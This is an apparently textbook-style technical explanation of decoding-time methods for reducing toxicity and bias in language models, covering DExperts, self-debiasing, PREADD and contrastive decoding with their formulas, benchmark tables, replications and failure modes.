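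All of these figures depend on the 2021 version of Perspective. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the published continuations with a newer version and got much lower scores. The average maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a 2022 method whose paper copied its comparison figures from the DExperts paper, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months for the same text. Most of the older methods kept their relative positions, although DAPT came out better than before, so the table's ranking is more reliable than its scores.

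A recent replication shows how much a toxicity score also depends on the test's set-up. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Satishkumar (2026) steered GPT-2 Small with the expert and anti-expert that Liu and colleagues had released. About 4.2% of the unsteered continuations of non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With DExperts at *α* = 1.5, none did. This confirms the direction of the original result, but "100% safe" is a much weaker finding than it sounds. They generated one continuation per prompt instead of the original test's 25, and they added a repetition penalty.

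Surana and colleagues then tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that disparage minority groups without slurs or swearing. On these prompts, 98.5% of the steered continuations scored below 0.5 for toxicity. They call this drop brittleness, but it is small, and the continuations were also 50% longer, which gave each one more chances to include something toxic. The more serious worry is that toxicity classifiers are known to be poor at detecting politely worded hate, so the real share of harmful continuations may be higher than 1.5%.

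### What human raters saw

Because Perspective makes mistakes, Liu and colleagues also had people evaluate the continuations. For 120 of the prompts, they paired continuations from DExperts with ones from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi, making 960 pairs in all. Three crowd workers judged which continuation in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, or called the two equal.

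When raters compared DExperts with each of the other methods, they more often judged DExperts less toxic. Against unsteered GPT-2, they did so 10% more often than the reverse. This difference looks modest beside the fall from 52% to 13% because the raters saw continuations drawn at random, not the worst of 25, and most random continuations are harmless even without steering.

They also rated DExperts as about equally fluent as GPT-2, which would mean that the rise in perplexity didn't bother readers. That finding has not held up well. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated the fluency evaluation with 96 new participants, again with three ratings per pair. The new participants rated the two continuations as equal less often than the original raters had. The share who preferred DExperts rose in all four comparisons, including from 30% to 39% against GPT-2 and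 from 26% to 42% against DAPT. The new raters weren't harsher on DExperts, but they disagreed with one another so much that the results are weak evidence. Their agreement averaged 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Dinkar and colleagues then collected 20 ratings per pair for part of the material, and the comparison with DAPT reversed. When seven of the participants rated the same pairs again a month later, they agreed only moderately with their own earlier answers. The task was part of the problem, because a 20-token continuation often stops mid-sentence and the instructions defined a fluent sentence as "grammatically correct and coherent" without explaining coherence. Three ratings per pair were too few for a question this vague, so there is little evidence for the claim that steering doesn't reduce fluency. The replication didn't cover the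 toxicity judgements.

### GPT-3 and 650 comments

Because DExperts needs only the base model's output, Liu and colleagues could also steer Ada, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered through an API, without access to the model's weights. At each step, the API returned only the 100 most likely tokens and their log probabilities. DExperts adjusted these probabilities using the large expert and anti-expert, then sampled from the 100 tokens.

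GPT-3's toxicity probability dropped from 0.515 to 0.111, and its average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293. These results are about the same as those for GPT-2 Large, although the expert and anti-expert were copies of a different model. Liu and colleagues give no perplexity for GPT-3, so the effect on its prose is unknown. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, so it can't be used with a service that returns only finished text.

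The DExperts researchers also tested how much toxic text an anti-expert needs. They trained pairs of experts and anti-experts on five amounts of data, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens, and ran each pair on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount is about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic set, and training on it takes about three minutes. Even this pair reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, and more data reduced it further. Each expert was trained on as many tokens as its anti-expert, so a user would also need several hundred harmless comments of the same kind.

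A small community whose idea of harmful language differs from Jigsaw's could take a few days to collect 650 examples of what it wants to avoid. A few hundred examples may be enough because GPT-2's original training data already contained plenty of toxic text, and the examples only need to bring out what the model learned from it. If so, an anti-expert for a kind of harm that is rare on the web might need more examples.

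### Time and memory

Liu and colleagues timed continuations of 20 tokens on a single graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large or DAPT | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, small pair | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium pair | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 | 2.6 |
| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large pair | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

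The DExperts paper summarizes this as two to three times the base model's time, which slightly understates the time for the large pair. GeDi appears slower here than in the GeDi paper's test, where it took 1.6 times as long as the base model. That test used GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size of the base model here, so the same small model added proportionally less time. DExperts should likewise add proportionally less time when a small pair steers a much larger base model.

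Surana and colleagues measured a far bigger slowdown, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds per continuation. Three copies of GPT-2 Small should take about three times as long as one, so most of the tenfold increase probably comes from their software, not from the method.

The expert and anti-expert also take up memory. A small pair adds about a third to GPT-2 Large's 774 million parameters, and a large pair triples the total. The large pair performs only slightly better, so the small one is usually the better choice. DAPT needs no extra memory or time after training, which could outweigh its higher toxicity in a product with millions of users.

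### Sentiment and the limits of pushing away

Subtracting the anti-expert alone worked fairly well for reducing toxicity. Liu and colleagues also tried it on sentiment, where the goal is to make text positive or negative, but it mostly failed.

To control sentiment, DExperts uses one model trained on positive film reviews and another trained on negative ones, each with fewer than 5,000 reviews. To generate positive text, it uses the positive model as the expert and the negative one as the anti-expert. Changing the sign of *α* swaps their roles. The experiments used *α* = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text because larger magnitudes reduced fluency more for a smaller gain in sentiment control.

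Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web text, had GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and used a classifier to label every continuation as positive or negative. From these openings they picked 2,500 negative prompts, for which all 25 continuations were negative, 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations, and 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25. The hard task is to write something positive after a negative prompt.

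| Method, steering towards positive | Positive after neutral prompts | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.28 |
| PPLM (10% of the prompts) | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.11 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7% | 4.4% | 46.00 |
| CTRL | 61.8% | 18.9% | 43.79 |
| DAPT | 77.2% | 14.2% | 30.52 |
| Positive expert alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.32 |
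| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.41 |
| DExperts, small pair | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.08 |
| DExperts, large pair | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.83 |

After a negative prompt, using only the negative anti-expert made 4.43% of the continuations positive, against 32% to 36% for the full method. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the anti-expert alone ran at a strength of 2.0 instead of 3.2, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that steering away from negative text doesn't give the model enough guidance towards positive text.

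The formula for the anti-expert alone suggests another reason. It uses the base model in place of the expert, and after these prompts the base model had written something negative 25 times out of 25. Cubing its probabilities strengthens that tendency, which the anti-expert has to cancel before it can have any other effect. The same thing happened in the opposite direction. Unsteered GPT-2 wrote positive text after positive prompts 99% of the time. Subtracting a positive anti-expert lowered this only to 94%, while the full method with the large pair lowered it to 36%.

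Toxicity is an easier case because the continuation only has to avoid abuse, and after a harmless prompt most of the base model's likely tokens already do. Producing a polite answer to a rude message is closer to the sentiment experiment and would probably require an expert.

The positive expert alone did best on the negative prompts, at 43.8%, but its perplexity was more than twice GPT-2's. Liu and colleagues' presentation includes an example that shows why. Given the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from", the positive expert generated text about "the emotions and ideas in the heart of the story", as if describing a film. DExperts, which uses the same model only as one side of a subtraction, generated text about experience, research and businesses.

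Human raters broadly agreed with the classifier. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM in 62% to 78% of comparisons. GeDi came close in sentiment, but the raters found its text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Steering towards negative text was easier than steering towards positive text, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a positive opening is easier to undermine than a negative one is to recover from. They also acknowledge that the ease of reversing direction is a risk, since with a negative *α*, the same files that make GPT-2 less toxic would make it more toxic.

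## Can a model serve as its own bad example?

For many languages and kinds of harm, nobody has collected the examples needed to train an anti-expert. Schick and colleagues introduced self-debiasing, which needs no training, labelled examples or second model. They put a sentence announcing toxic text in front of the prompt and use the base model's resulting predictions in place of an anti-expert's. The method can only work if the base model can already detect the fault that the sentence describes, so they tested that ability first.

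### Can the model recognise toxic text?

Schick and colleagues call the test self-diagnosis. To check whether "I'm going to hunt you down!" is a threat, the program puts the text in quotation marks, adds the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" and ends with the word "Answer:". It then reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next token and ignores all others. If *q*(*x*, *y*) is this input for a text *x* and a fault *y*, the score is

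$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid q(x,y))}{P(\text{Yes} \mid q(x,y)) + P(\text{No} \mid q(x,y))}$$

For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the score is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have written something else.

The test covered six faults that Perspective also scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each fault, Schick and colleagues took 20,000 sentences written by GPT-2, half from the top of Perspective's scale and half from the bottom, and counted how often a model's classification matched Perspective's. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of them. GPT-2 XL averaged 72.7%, and the largest, 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 reached 87.3%.

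These figures probably overstate how well the models do, because the sentences come from the two ends of the scale and few are borderline. On the other hand, Perspective is an imperfect judge. On a small sample, Gehman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between its scores and those of human raters. The correlation between GPT-2 XL's toxicity scores and Perspective's was almost the same, at 0.64.

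Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" changed little, but deleting the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from the prompt unexpectedly made almost every model much worse. Large models could work from the phrase "toxic language" alone, while small ones needed a definition.

Self-debiasing intervenes at each token as the model writes. Using self-diagnosis to discard bad sentences after the model has written them wastes computation, and it doesn't help when almost every sentence the model writes is bad.

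### Lowering only what the prefix raises

The program runs the base model twice on the text so far, once as it stands and once with a prefix such as "The following text contains a threat:". The prefix encourages the fault, so tokens that lead to it should become more likely. For each token *w*, the program takes the difference between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta(w) = P(w \mid x) - P(w \mid \text{prefix}_y,\, x)$$

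A negative difference means that the prefix raised the token's probability. The program lowers the weight of these tokens and leaves the rest alone:

$$\tilde{P}(w \mid x) \propto m(w)\,P(w \mid x), \qquad m(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta(w) \ge 0 \\ \max\{0.01,\; e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}\} & \text{if } \Delta(w) < 0 \end{cases}$$

The steering strength *λ* sets how quickly the multiplier shrinks as the difference grows. It is unrelated to the *λ* in GeDi's training loss. Schick and colleagues considered giving every suspect token a probability of zero, but a model that gives the correct next word zero probability even once has infinite perplexity. The exponential was sometimes so small that the computer rounded it to zero, so they added the floor of 0.01.

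To steer away from several faults at once, the program runs the model with a separate prefix for each fault and uses the lowest difference. A token that looks harmless under five prefixes but threatening under the sixth still gets the full penalty for a threat.

In the running example, the anti-expert's invented probabilities can stand in for those of the base model with a prefix.

| Next token | Without prefix | With prefix | Difference | Multiplier, *λ* = 10 | Steered, *λ* = 10 | Steered, *λ* = 100 |
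|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.150 | 1 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| her | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.250 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.005 |
| the | 0.24 | 0.149 | +0.091 | 1 | 0.354 | 0.367 |
| xylophone | 0.01 | 0.001 | +0.009 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

At *λ* = 10, "her" falls from 35% to about 4%. The lost probability goes to the other three tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, so "his" remains exactly 1.67 times as likely as "the", and "xylophone" rises only from 1% to 1.5%. No multiplier exceeds 1, so self-debiasing doesn't need the nucleus cut that DExperts needs. At *λ* = 100, the floor takes effect and "her" stays at half a percent.

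The formula uses differences between probabilities, whereas DExperts uses ratios, so the two treat rare words very differently. Suppose a prefix raises the probability of a slur from 0.001 to 0.01. The difference is only −0.009, so at *λ* = 10 the slur loses just 9% of its weight. In DExperts at *α* = 2, a tenfold ratio between anti-expert and expert would reduce its weight by 99%. Common words can instead lose too much weight. If the prefix raises the probability of "I" from 0.20 to 0.25, "I" loses 39% of its weight at *λ* = 10 and 99% at *λ* = 100, whether or not it leads to toxic text.

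The formula is also weak when the base model already gives a toxic token a high probability. If a token has a probability of 0.95 without the prefix, the prefix can add at most 0.05, and at *λ* = 10 the token keeps a probability of at least 0.92. This may explain one of the failures that Schick and colleagues report. Their prompt quotes a man swearing at a mother in a police report, and GPT-2 XL continued it by repeating "I'm going to kill you" three times. With self-debiasing at *λ* = 10, the continuation was identical.

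### Results on the hardest prompts

Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that lead many models to write highly toxic text. They steered away from all six faults at once. For each prompt, they generated one 20-token continuation with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. Because each prompt has only one continuation, the percentages below are shares of all continuations and cannot be compared with the worst-of-25 figures for DExperts.

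Perplexity also means something different here. It measures how well each model predicts a set of Wikipedia articles written by people, so a rise means that steering makes the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

| Method | Toxicity | Threats | Average of six faults | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 61.1% | 16.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
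| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 50 | 34.7% | 7.8% | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Self-debiasing, *λ* = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 17.6% | 21.4 |
| Keywords only, *λ* = 100 | 36.9% | 8.9% | 22.3% | 19.5 |
| Word filter | 44.5% | 15.4% | 27.2% | – |
| Word filter and self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | 36.5% | 11.7% | 22.2% | – |
| DAPT | 51.5% | 12.7% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| DAPT and self-debiasing, *λ* = 10 | 40.8% | 10.1% | 25.0% | 18.9 |

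At *λ* = 10, self-debiasing removed about a quarter of the faults with almost no increase in perplexity. At *λ* = 100, it removed more than half, but perplexity rose by 22% and nearly three in ten continuations were still toxic.

The word filter, a list of 403 banned words, did about as well on average as self-debiasing at its mildest setting, but it hardly reduced threats, since threats can be made without banned words. DAPT did worse than both, though it was trained on only 10,000 documents. Adding self-debiasing to either method brought a further reduction of about a fifth or a quarter, so the methods catch partly different text.

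In the keyword row, single words such as "rude" and "racist" replace the descriptions. They did worse than the full descriptions at *λ* = 50 and gave slightly higher perplexity, which suggests that GPT-2 XL uses the longer wording.

Crowd workers then judged continuations for 100 of the prompts, with and without self-debiasing at *λ* = 100. They found each fault less often than Perspective did, but self-debiasing still halved the average rate, from 25.2% to 12.7%. They also rated the steered text as slightly more fluent (87% against 83%) and more coherent (91% against 86%). With three ratings per continuation and only fair agreement on fluency, the small improvement means little, but the raters saw no sign of the damage that the higher perplexity would suggest.

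### Stereotypes

Perspective doesn't measure most kinds of social bias, so Schick and colleagues also used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. One pair matches "fat people can never really be attractive" with the same sentence about thin people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and 50% is ideal. They tested two versions of BERT and one of RoBERTa, models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, at *λ* = 50. The table gives the scores overall and for five of the nine categories.

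| Bias | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine categories | 60.5 → 56.8 | 59.7 → 56.4 | 65.5 → 58.8 |
| Race or colour | 58.1 → 54.5 | 60.1 → 54.1 | 64.2 → 52.3 |
| Occupation | 59.9 → 60.5 | 56.4 → 51.2 | 66.9 → 64.5 |
| Age | 55.2 → 48.3 | 55.2 → 57.5 | 71.3 → 64.4 |
| Disability | 61.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 75.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 |
| Sexual orientation | 67.9 → 77.4 | 65.5 → 69.1 | 64.3 → 67.9 |

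The overall score improved for all three models, but the score for sexual orientation got worse in each. Schick and colleagues point to pairs such as "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight men. Both sentences discriminate by sexual orientation, so the prefix makes both more likely without favoring either. Some categories contain only a few dozen pairs, so changes of a few points may come from two or three sentences.

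RoBERTa improved the most, by 6.7 points. Its training data included web text with far more bias than BERT's books and Wikipedia articles, and Schick and colleagues guess that this exposure helped it recognise bias and therefore avoid it. But RoBERTa also started further from 50%. It closed 43% of that distance, while the BERT models closed about 35% of theirs, so its lead was much smaller by this measure. The models also differ in other ways, so testing the guess required an experiment that varied only the toxic training data, which other researchers later ran.

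Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, independently tested self-debiasing against four other methods and judged it the strongest because it was the most consistent. Self-debiasing lowered GPT-2's stereotype scores for gender, race and religion on both CrowS-Pairs and a second benchmark, StereoSet. The reductions on StereoSet were only 1.6 to 2.8 points, and SentenceDebias, one of the other methods, achieved larger ones. But SentenceDebias raised GPT-2's perplexity from 30.2 to 65.5, while self-debiasing raised it to 31.9.

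This comparison matters because a model that picked sentences at random would score a perfect 50%. Meade and colleagues therefore warn that a method can appear to reduce bias by making the model worse at language. There is little sign that self-debiasing does this to GPT-2, but more with BERT, where a related measure of perplexity rose by 23%.

### Why not ask for good text?

Schick and colleagues give three reasons for requesting abusive text and then steering away from it, instead of simply asking for text without abuse. They argue for these reasons but do not test the direct request themselves.

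One reason is that a direct request usually contains a negation, such as "does not contain a threat", and language models handled negation badly. In *PREADD*, Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) made the missing comparison between a negated prefix and subtracting the effect of a toxic one. They used OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that was not trained to follow instructions. The negated prefix described the text to come as text that "does not perpetuate negative stereotypes", is not threatening or sexually explicit, and contains no profanity. The toxic prefix described the opposite, and they subtracted its effect with the formula DExperts uses without an expert, at a strength of 1.

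| OPT-6.7B | Toxicity, random prompts | Toxicity, most toxic prompts | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.152 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| Negated prefix | 0.200 | 0.441 | 0.254 |
| Toxic or sexist prefix, subtracted | 0.134 | 0.299 | 0.157 |

Asking for clean text made the output more toxic than asking for nothing, while subtracting the toxic request made it less toxic. The gender test, which used a prefix about gender stereotypes, showed the same pattern. This test measures how far the probability of a female pronoun is from one half after sentences about 40 occupations. For a mechanic, that probability was 0.28 without steering, 0.11 with the negated prefix and 0.51 with subtraction. But part of the gain is a general shift towards "she", because subtraction made female pronouns more likely for 33 of the 40 occupations, including hairdressers, for whom they were already too likely.

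Newer models still have trouble with negation. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) reports that larger models did worse on negated prompts than smaller ones. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six more recent open-weight models in *How Language Models Process Negation*. The models preferred the right answer to negated prompts only 45% to 58% of the time, and some completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation moved the logits in the right direction in over 95% of cases, but the shift was often too small to change the answer.

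Even the latest commercial models make this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" On questions each model had answered correctly without the "not", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Such questions are odd enough that a person might take the "not" for a typing error, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle a plain request to be civil.

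Instructions not to use a particular word are closer to the case at hand, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that forbidding a word makes models more likely to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) also found this effect, but in most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability too little or not at all.

Negation is still an obstacle, but a direct request can avoid it, as in "The following text is polite and respectful." Neither Schick and colleagues nor Pei and colleagues tried such a prefix against toxicity, but Pei and colleagues did try one for sentiment. A prefix announcing a very positive text raised the share of positive continuations after negative film reviews from 14% to 37%, and doubling the prefix's effect on the logits raised it to 62%. When the desired quality can be named without negation, asking for it helps,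 and contrastive decoding can amplify the request.

Schick and colleagues also give convenience as a reason, because taking the minimum over several prefixes handles any number of faults. A direct request can also list several faults, as the negated prefix for OPT did. With separate prefixes, a token receives the full penalty for its worst fault, but each prefix requires an extra run of the model.

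Their most important argument is that asking for bad text in order to steer away from it interferes less with the rest of the output than asking directly for harmless text. A person who reads "The following text is not racist:" expects a sentence that somebody might mistake for racism, rather than one on an unrelated subject. A model trained on human writing should make similar predictions, so the direct request pulls its output towards the subject it is meant to avoid. This could also explain why the negated prefix made OPT more toxic, but OPT may instead have failed to process "not", and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Self-debiasing doesn't change the relative probabilities of words it hasn't flagged, such as "his" and "the" in the example.

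But that guarantee covers only the words that the program doesn't flag. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so whenever the prefix lowers the probability of some tokens, it must raise the probability of others. Some of those will be harmless words that suit the style of a text with such an introduction. Schick and colleagues admit that their method often penalizes harmless words too heavily. Judging by perplexity, this seems to do little damage at *λ* = 10 and noticeably more at *λ* = 100.

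### Costs and a trained alternative

Self-debiasing needs no training, but steering away from six faults takes seven runs of the full base model for every token. DExperts with a small expert and anti-expert adds two runs of a much smaller model. Self-debiasing therefore makes more sense for an experiment or a rare language than for a busy service.

The method also judges each token by what comes before it, so a word that looks bad at that point may prove harmless once the sentence is complete. Beam search only partly corrects this. Because of these limits and the method's dependence on wording, Schick and colleagues say nobody should rely on it alone. They see its main attraction as letting users choose what counts as a fault. A crime writer could leave violence off the list, and groups that work against hate speech could write descriptions for their own language and country without building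 a dataset.

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, used a method that falls between prompting and training an anti-expert on human comments. They gave GPT-2 highly toxic prompts, collected about 130,000 of its continuations and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on them, so the anti-expert was made entirely from the model's own writing. As GPT-2 Large generates text, the program keeps its ten most likely tokens and favours those to which the toxic copy gives the lowest probability. The average toxicity score fell from 49 to 26 out of 100 after toxic prompts and from 22 to 14 after ordinary story prompts. The story prompts are the cleaner test because the toxic copy was trained on continuations of the same kind of toxic prompts.

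Generation took only 1.4 times as long as without steering. But Xu and colleagues set their formula to use the base model only to choose the ten candidates. In the running example, this would give "xylophone" 99% of the probability if it were one of the ten.

*Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) tailors the bad example to each prompt instead. The model writes several continuations, and the method uses the Yes-or-No question from self-diagnosis to select the worst one for each kind of toxicity. It then puts the selected continuations in front of the prompt as the text to steer away from.

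## Why does subtraction work, and when does it fail?

Subtraction works best when the expert and the anti-expert differ only in toxicity. What they share then cancels, and the remaining difference indicates which tokens tend to lead to abuse. In practice the two models also differ in other ways, and for rare words the difference may be little more than noise. Steering one token at a time also gives different results from selecting whole texts that are harmless.

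### What cancels and what remains

For any next token, let *s* stand for everything that affects both models' log probabilities equally, such as grammar, subject and the habits of people who comment on news sites. Let *t* be the effect of toxicity and *δ* each model's error. The difference is then

$$\ln P^{+} - \ln P^{-} = (s + t^{+} + \delta^{+}) - (s + t^{-} + \delta^{-}) = (t^{+} - t^{-}) + (\delta^{+} - \delta^{-})$$

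Subtraction cancels the shared part *s*. *GeDi* gives the example of a model trained on film reviews, which tends to predict "cinematic" under either label, so the comparison does not favor the word.

If the base model replaces the expert, subtraction also penalizes anything that is more common in comments than on the web at large, even if it isn't toxic. Suppose the expert and the anti-expert both give "I" a probability of 0.15 because commenters use it often, while the base model, trained on all kinds of web pages, gives it 0.05. With the expert, the ratio is 1 and "I" keeps its weight. With the base model in its place, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and at *α* = 2 "I" loses 89% of its weight. Liu and colleagues suggest that this weaker contrast is why the version without an expert wrote less fluent and less varied text.

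Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, warn of a similar problem when two models learn from different texts. If the subtracted model is more likely than the main one to mention Biden rather than Trump, subtraction shifts probability towards Trump, even in a sentence about who was president in 2021. A matched expert reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If insults are more common in comments on certain subjects, toxic and non-toxic comments also differ in subject, and subtraction doesn't cancel that difference.

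Errors cancel only if the models make the same ones. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, work this out for a strong model and a weaker version of it. Suppose that the strong model's logits have random errors with a standard deviation of *ε*, and the weak model's errors are *k* times as large. After subtraction at strength *α*, the error is

$$(1+\alpha)\,\delta_{\text{strong}} - \alpha\,\delta_{\text{weak}}$$

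If the weak model makes the same errors but *k* times as large, the standard deviation shrinks to (1 − *α*(*k* − 1))*ε*. If the errors are independent, it grows to *ε* times the square root of (1 + *α*)² + *α*²*k*². With *α* = 0.5 and *k* = 1.5, the standard deviation is 0.75*ε* when the errors are shared and 1.68*ε* when they are independent.

The same arithmetic applies to DExperts. Identical errors in the expert and the anti-expert cancel, leaving only the base model's errors. If all three models have independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of the combined error at *α* = 2 is three times the base model's. This is a good reason to make the expert and the anti-expert from copies of the same model, as Liu and colleagues did. But there is little experimental support for this. Tao and colleagues combined subtraction with another technique and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's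 average score on law, mathematics and logic only from 49.8% to 50.8%.

### When both models are guessing

Without the nucleus cut, DExperts at *α* = 2 raises "xylophone" from 1% to 28% in the running example, because the expert gives the word ten times the anti-expert's probability and *α* = 2 squares that ratio to 100.

The two probabilities for "xylophone" differ by less than one percentage point, but subtraction works on logits, where the gap is 2.3, compared with only 1.1 for "her". Training does little to make tiny probabilities like those for "xylophone" accurate, because a model's loss depends mainly on the words that occur, so it is largely an accident whether a model gives an absurd word a probability of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand.

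These accidents don't average out. Suppose the tail of the distribution holds thousands of absurd words with a combined probability of 1%. For words making up half of that 1%, the expert's probability is ten times the anti-expert's, and for the rest it is a tenth. At *α* = 2, the first half grows a hundredfold and the second almost disappears, so the tail as a whole grows about fiftyfold. If the sensible words keep their weight, about one word in three now comes from the tail.

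### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, use subtraction to improve a model's prose, and they ran into the same problem. They compare a large model with a small one from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, without training either on toxic text. Both models sometimes repeat themselves or drift off the subject, but the small one does so more. A token that the large model rates much more highly than the small one should therefore be a good choice. The score of a token *v* is

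$$\text{score}(v) = \begin{cases} \ln P_{\text{large}}(v) - \ln P_{\text{small}}(v) & \text{if } P_{\text{large}}(v) \ge 0.1\,\max_w P_{\text{large}}(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A beam search then looks for text with a high total score. The condition in the first line is the plausibility rule, which allows only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the top token.

The method fails without this rule. In one example from Li and colleagues, the large model gives the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, and the small model gives it eight in a hundred trillion. The ratio is about 37,500, so "NetMessage" scores higher than every sensible word. When they removed the rule, the score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01, and perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000.

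The rule also fixes the opposite failure, where a correct token scores too low because both models are confident in it. OPT's vocabulary splits "unicorn" into two tokens, and after "unic" both models are about 99% sure of the ending. The difference between them is almost zero, so subtraction alone scores the correct ending below many wrong ones. The large model is so confident that the rule leaves the correct ending as the only candidate. DExperts is less exposed to this failure because it adds the difference to the base model's logits instead of using the difference alone. If its expert and anti-expert agree on an ending, the base model's probability for that ending stays at about 99%.

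In the running example, the plausibility rule drops words with a probability below 0.04, a tenth of the top probability. Like the nucleus, it drops "xylophone" and keeps the other three words. The two methods differ when one word is far more probable than many unlikely ones. Suppose the top word has a probability of 0.5 and 500 others have 0.001 each. A nucleus of 0.9 includes 400 of the unlikely words, while the plausibility rule excludes them all. If the expert and the anti-expert disagree about those 400 words by a factor of three in random directions, DExperts at *α* = 2 raises the words' combined share from 44% to 78%. The nucleus therefore prevents the worst cases of the rare-token failure but leaves milder ones. A stricter cut-off would help, though Chang and colleagues point out that cutting too many candidates makes the text monotonous.

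A useful anti-expert has to share the base model's faults, but to a greater degree. Li and colleagues got better text as the size gap between the two models grew, and highly repetitive text when they used the same model on both sides. But a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, was too crude to be useful, and MAUVE fell to 0.73. Its mistakes are unlike the large model's, so subtracting them corrects little, which fits Tao and colleagues' analysis of errors. Subtraction also made summaries worse, because a small model trained to summarise is already fairly good at it, and subtracting its predictions loses more than it gains.

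Where those conditions held, human raters judged the method's text more coherent than nucleus sampling's 2.6 times as often as the reverse, and more fluent 1.4 times as often.

Chang and colleagues explain this success as extrapolation. They study a version that subtracts only a fraction 1/*T* of the small model's logits. If each token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, the result is proportional to the logit of a larger, imaginary model. For a large model of size *S* and a small one of size *s*, the imaginary model has size

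$$S_{\text{imaginary}} = \left(\frac{S^{T}}{s}\right)^{1/(T-1)}$$

With *T* = 2, subtracting a model of 70 million parameters from one of 6.9 billion approximates a model of about 680 billion. This helps only where the straight line holds, and for easy questions it often doesn't. Chang and colleagues give a question whose clues point to bees. Both models give "Bees" a high probability, but the large one also gives some to "Invertebrates", a rare word to which the small one gives almost none. Extrapolating this rise puts "Invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates can't fly. They call this "obvious blindness". Their remedy uses models of intermediate size to estimate where each probability levels off. On two language tests, it brought the 6.9-billion-parameter model to about the level of one with 12 billion.

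DExperts without an expert is also an extrapolation. Its formula, (1 + *α*)*z* − *αz*<sup>−</sup>, follows a straight line from the anti-expert's logits through the base model's and beyond them. At *α* = 2, it goes twice as far past the base model as the base model is from the anti-expert. No model was trained to produce the resulting logits, so there is no guarantee that the text will be civil rather than merely strange. In the full method, the expert and the anti-expert determine the direction, which makes the extrapolation safer, but a large *α* still pushes the logits beyond anything either model learned.

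### One word at a time or the whole text

A word that is harmless in itself can still lead to toxic text. Suppose a base model starts half its texts with A and half with B, and 90% of the texts that start with A turn out toxic, compared with 10% of those that start with B. The ideal steering method would produce the base model's non-toxic texts in their original proportions, which one could also do by generating many texts and discarding the toxic ones. The table shows how often each method would start with A if its models were perfect.

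| Method | Texts that begin with A |
|---|---|
| Discarding toxic texts | 10% |
| Banning toxic words as they arise | 50% |
| GeDi, *ω* = 1, no length scaling | 10% |
| DExperts, *α* = 1 | 1.2% |
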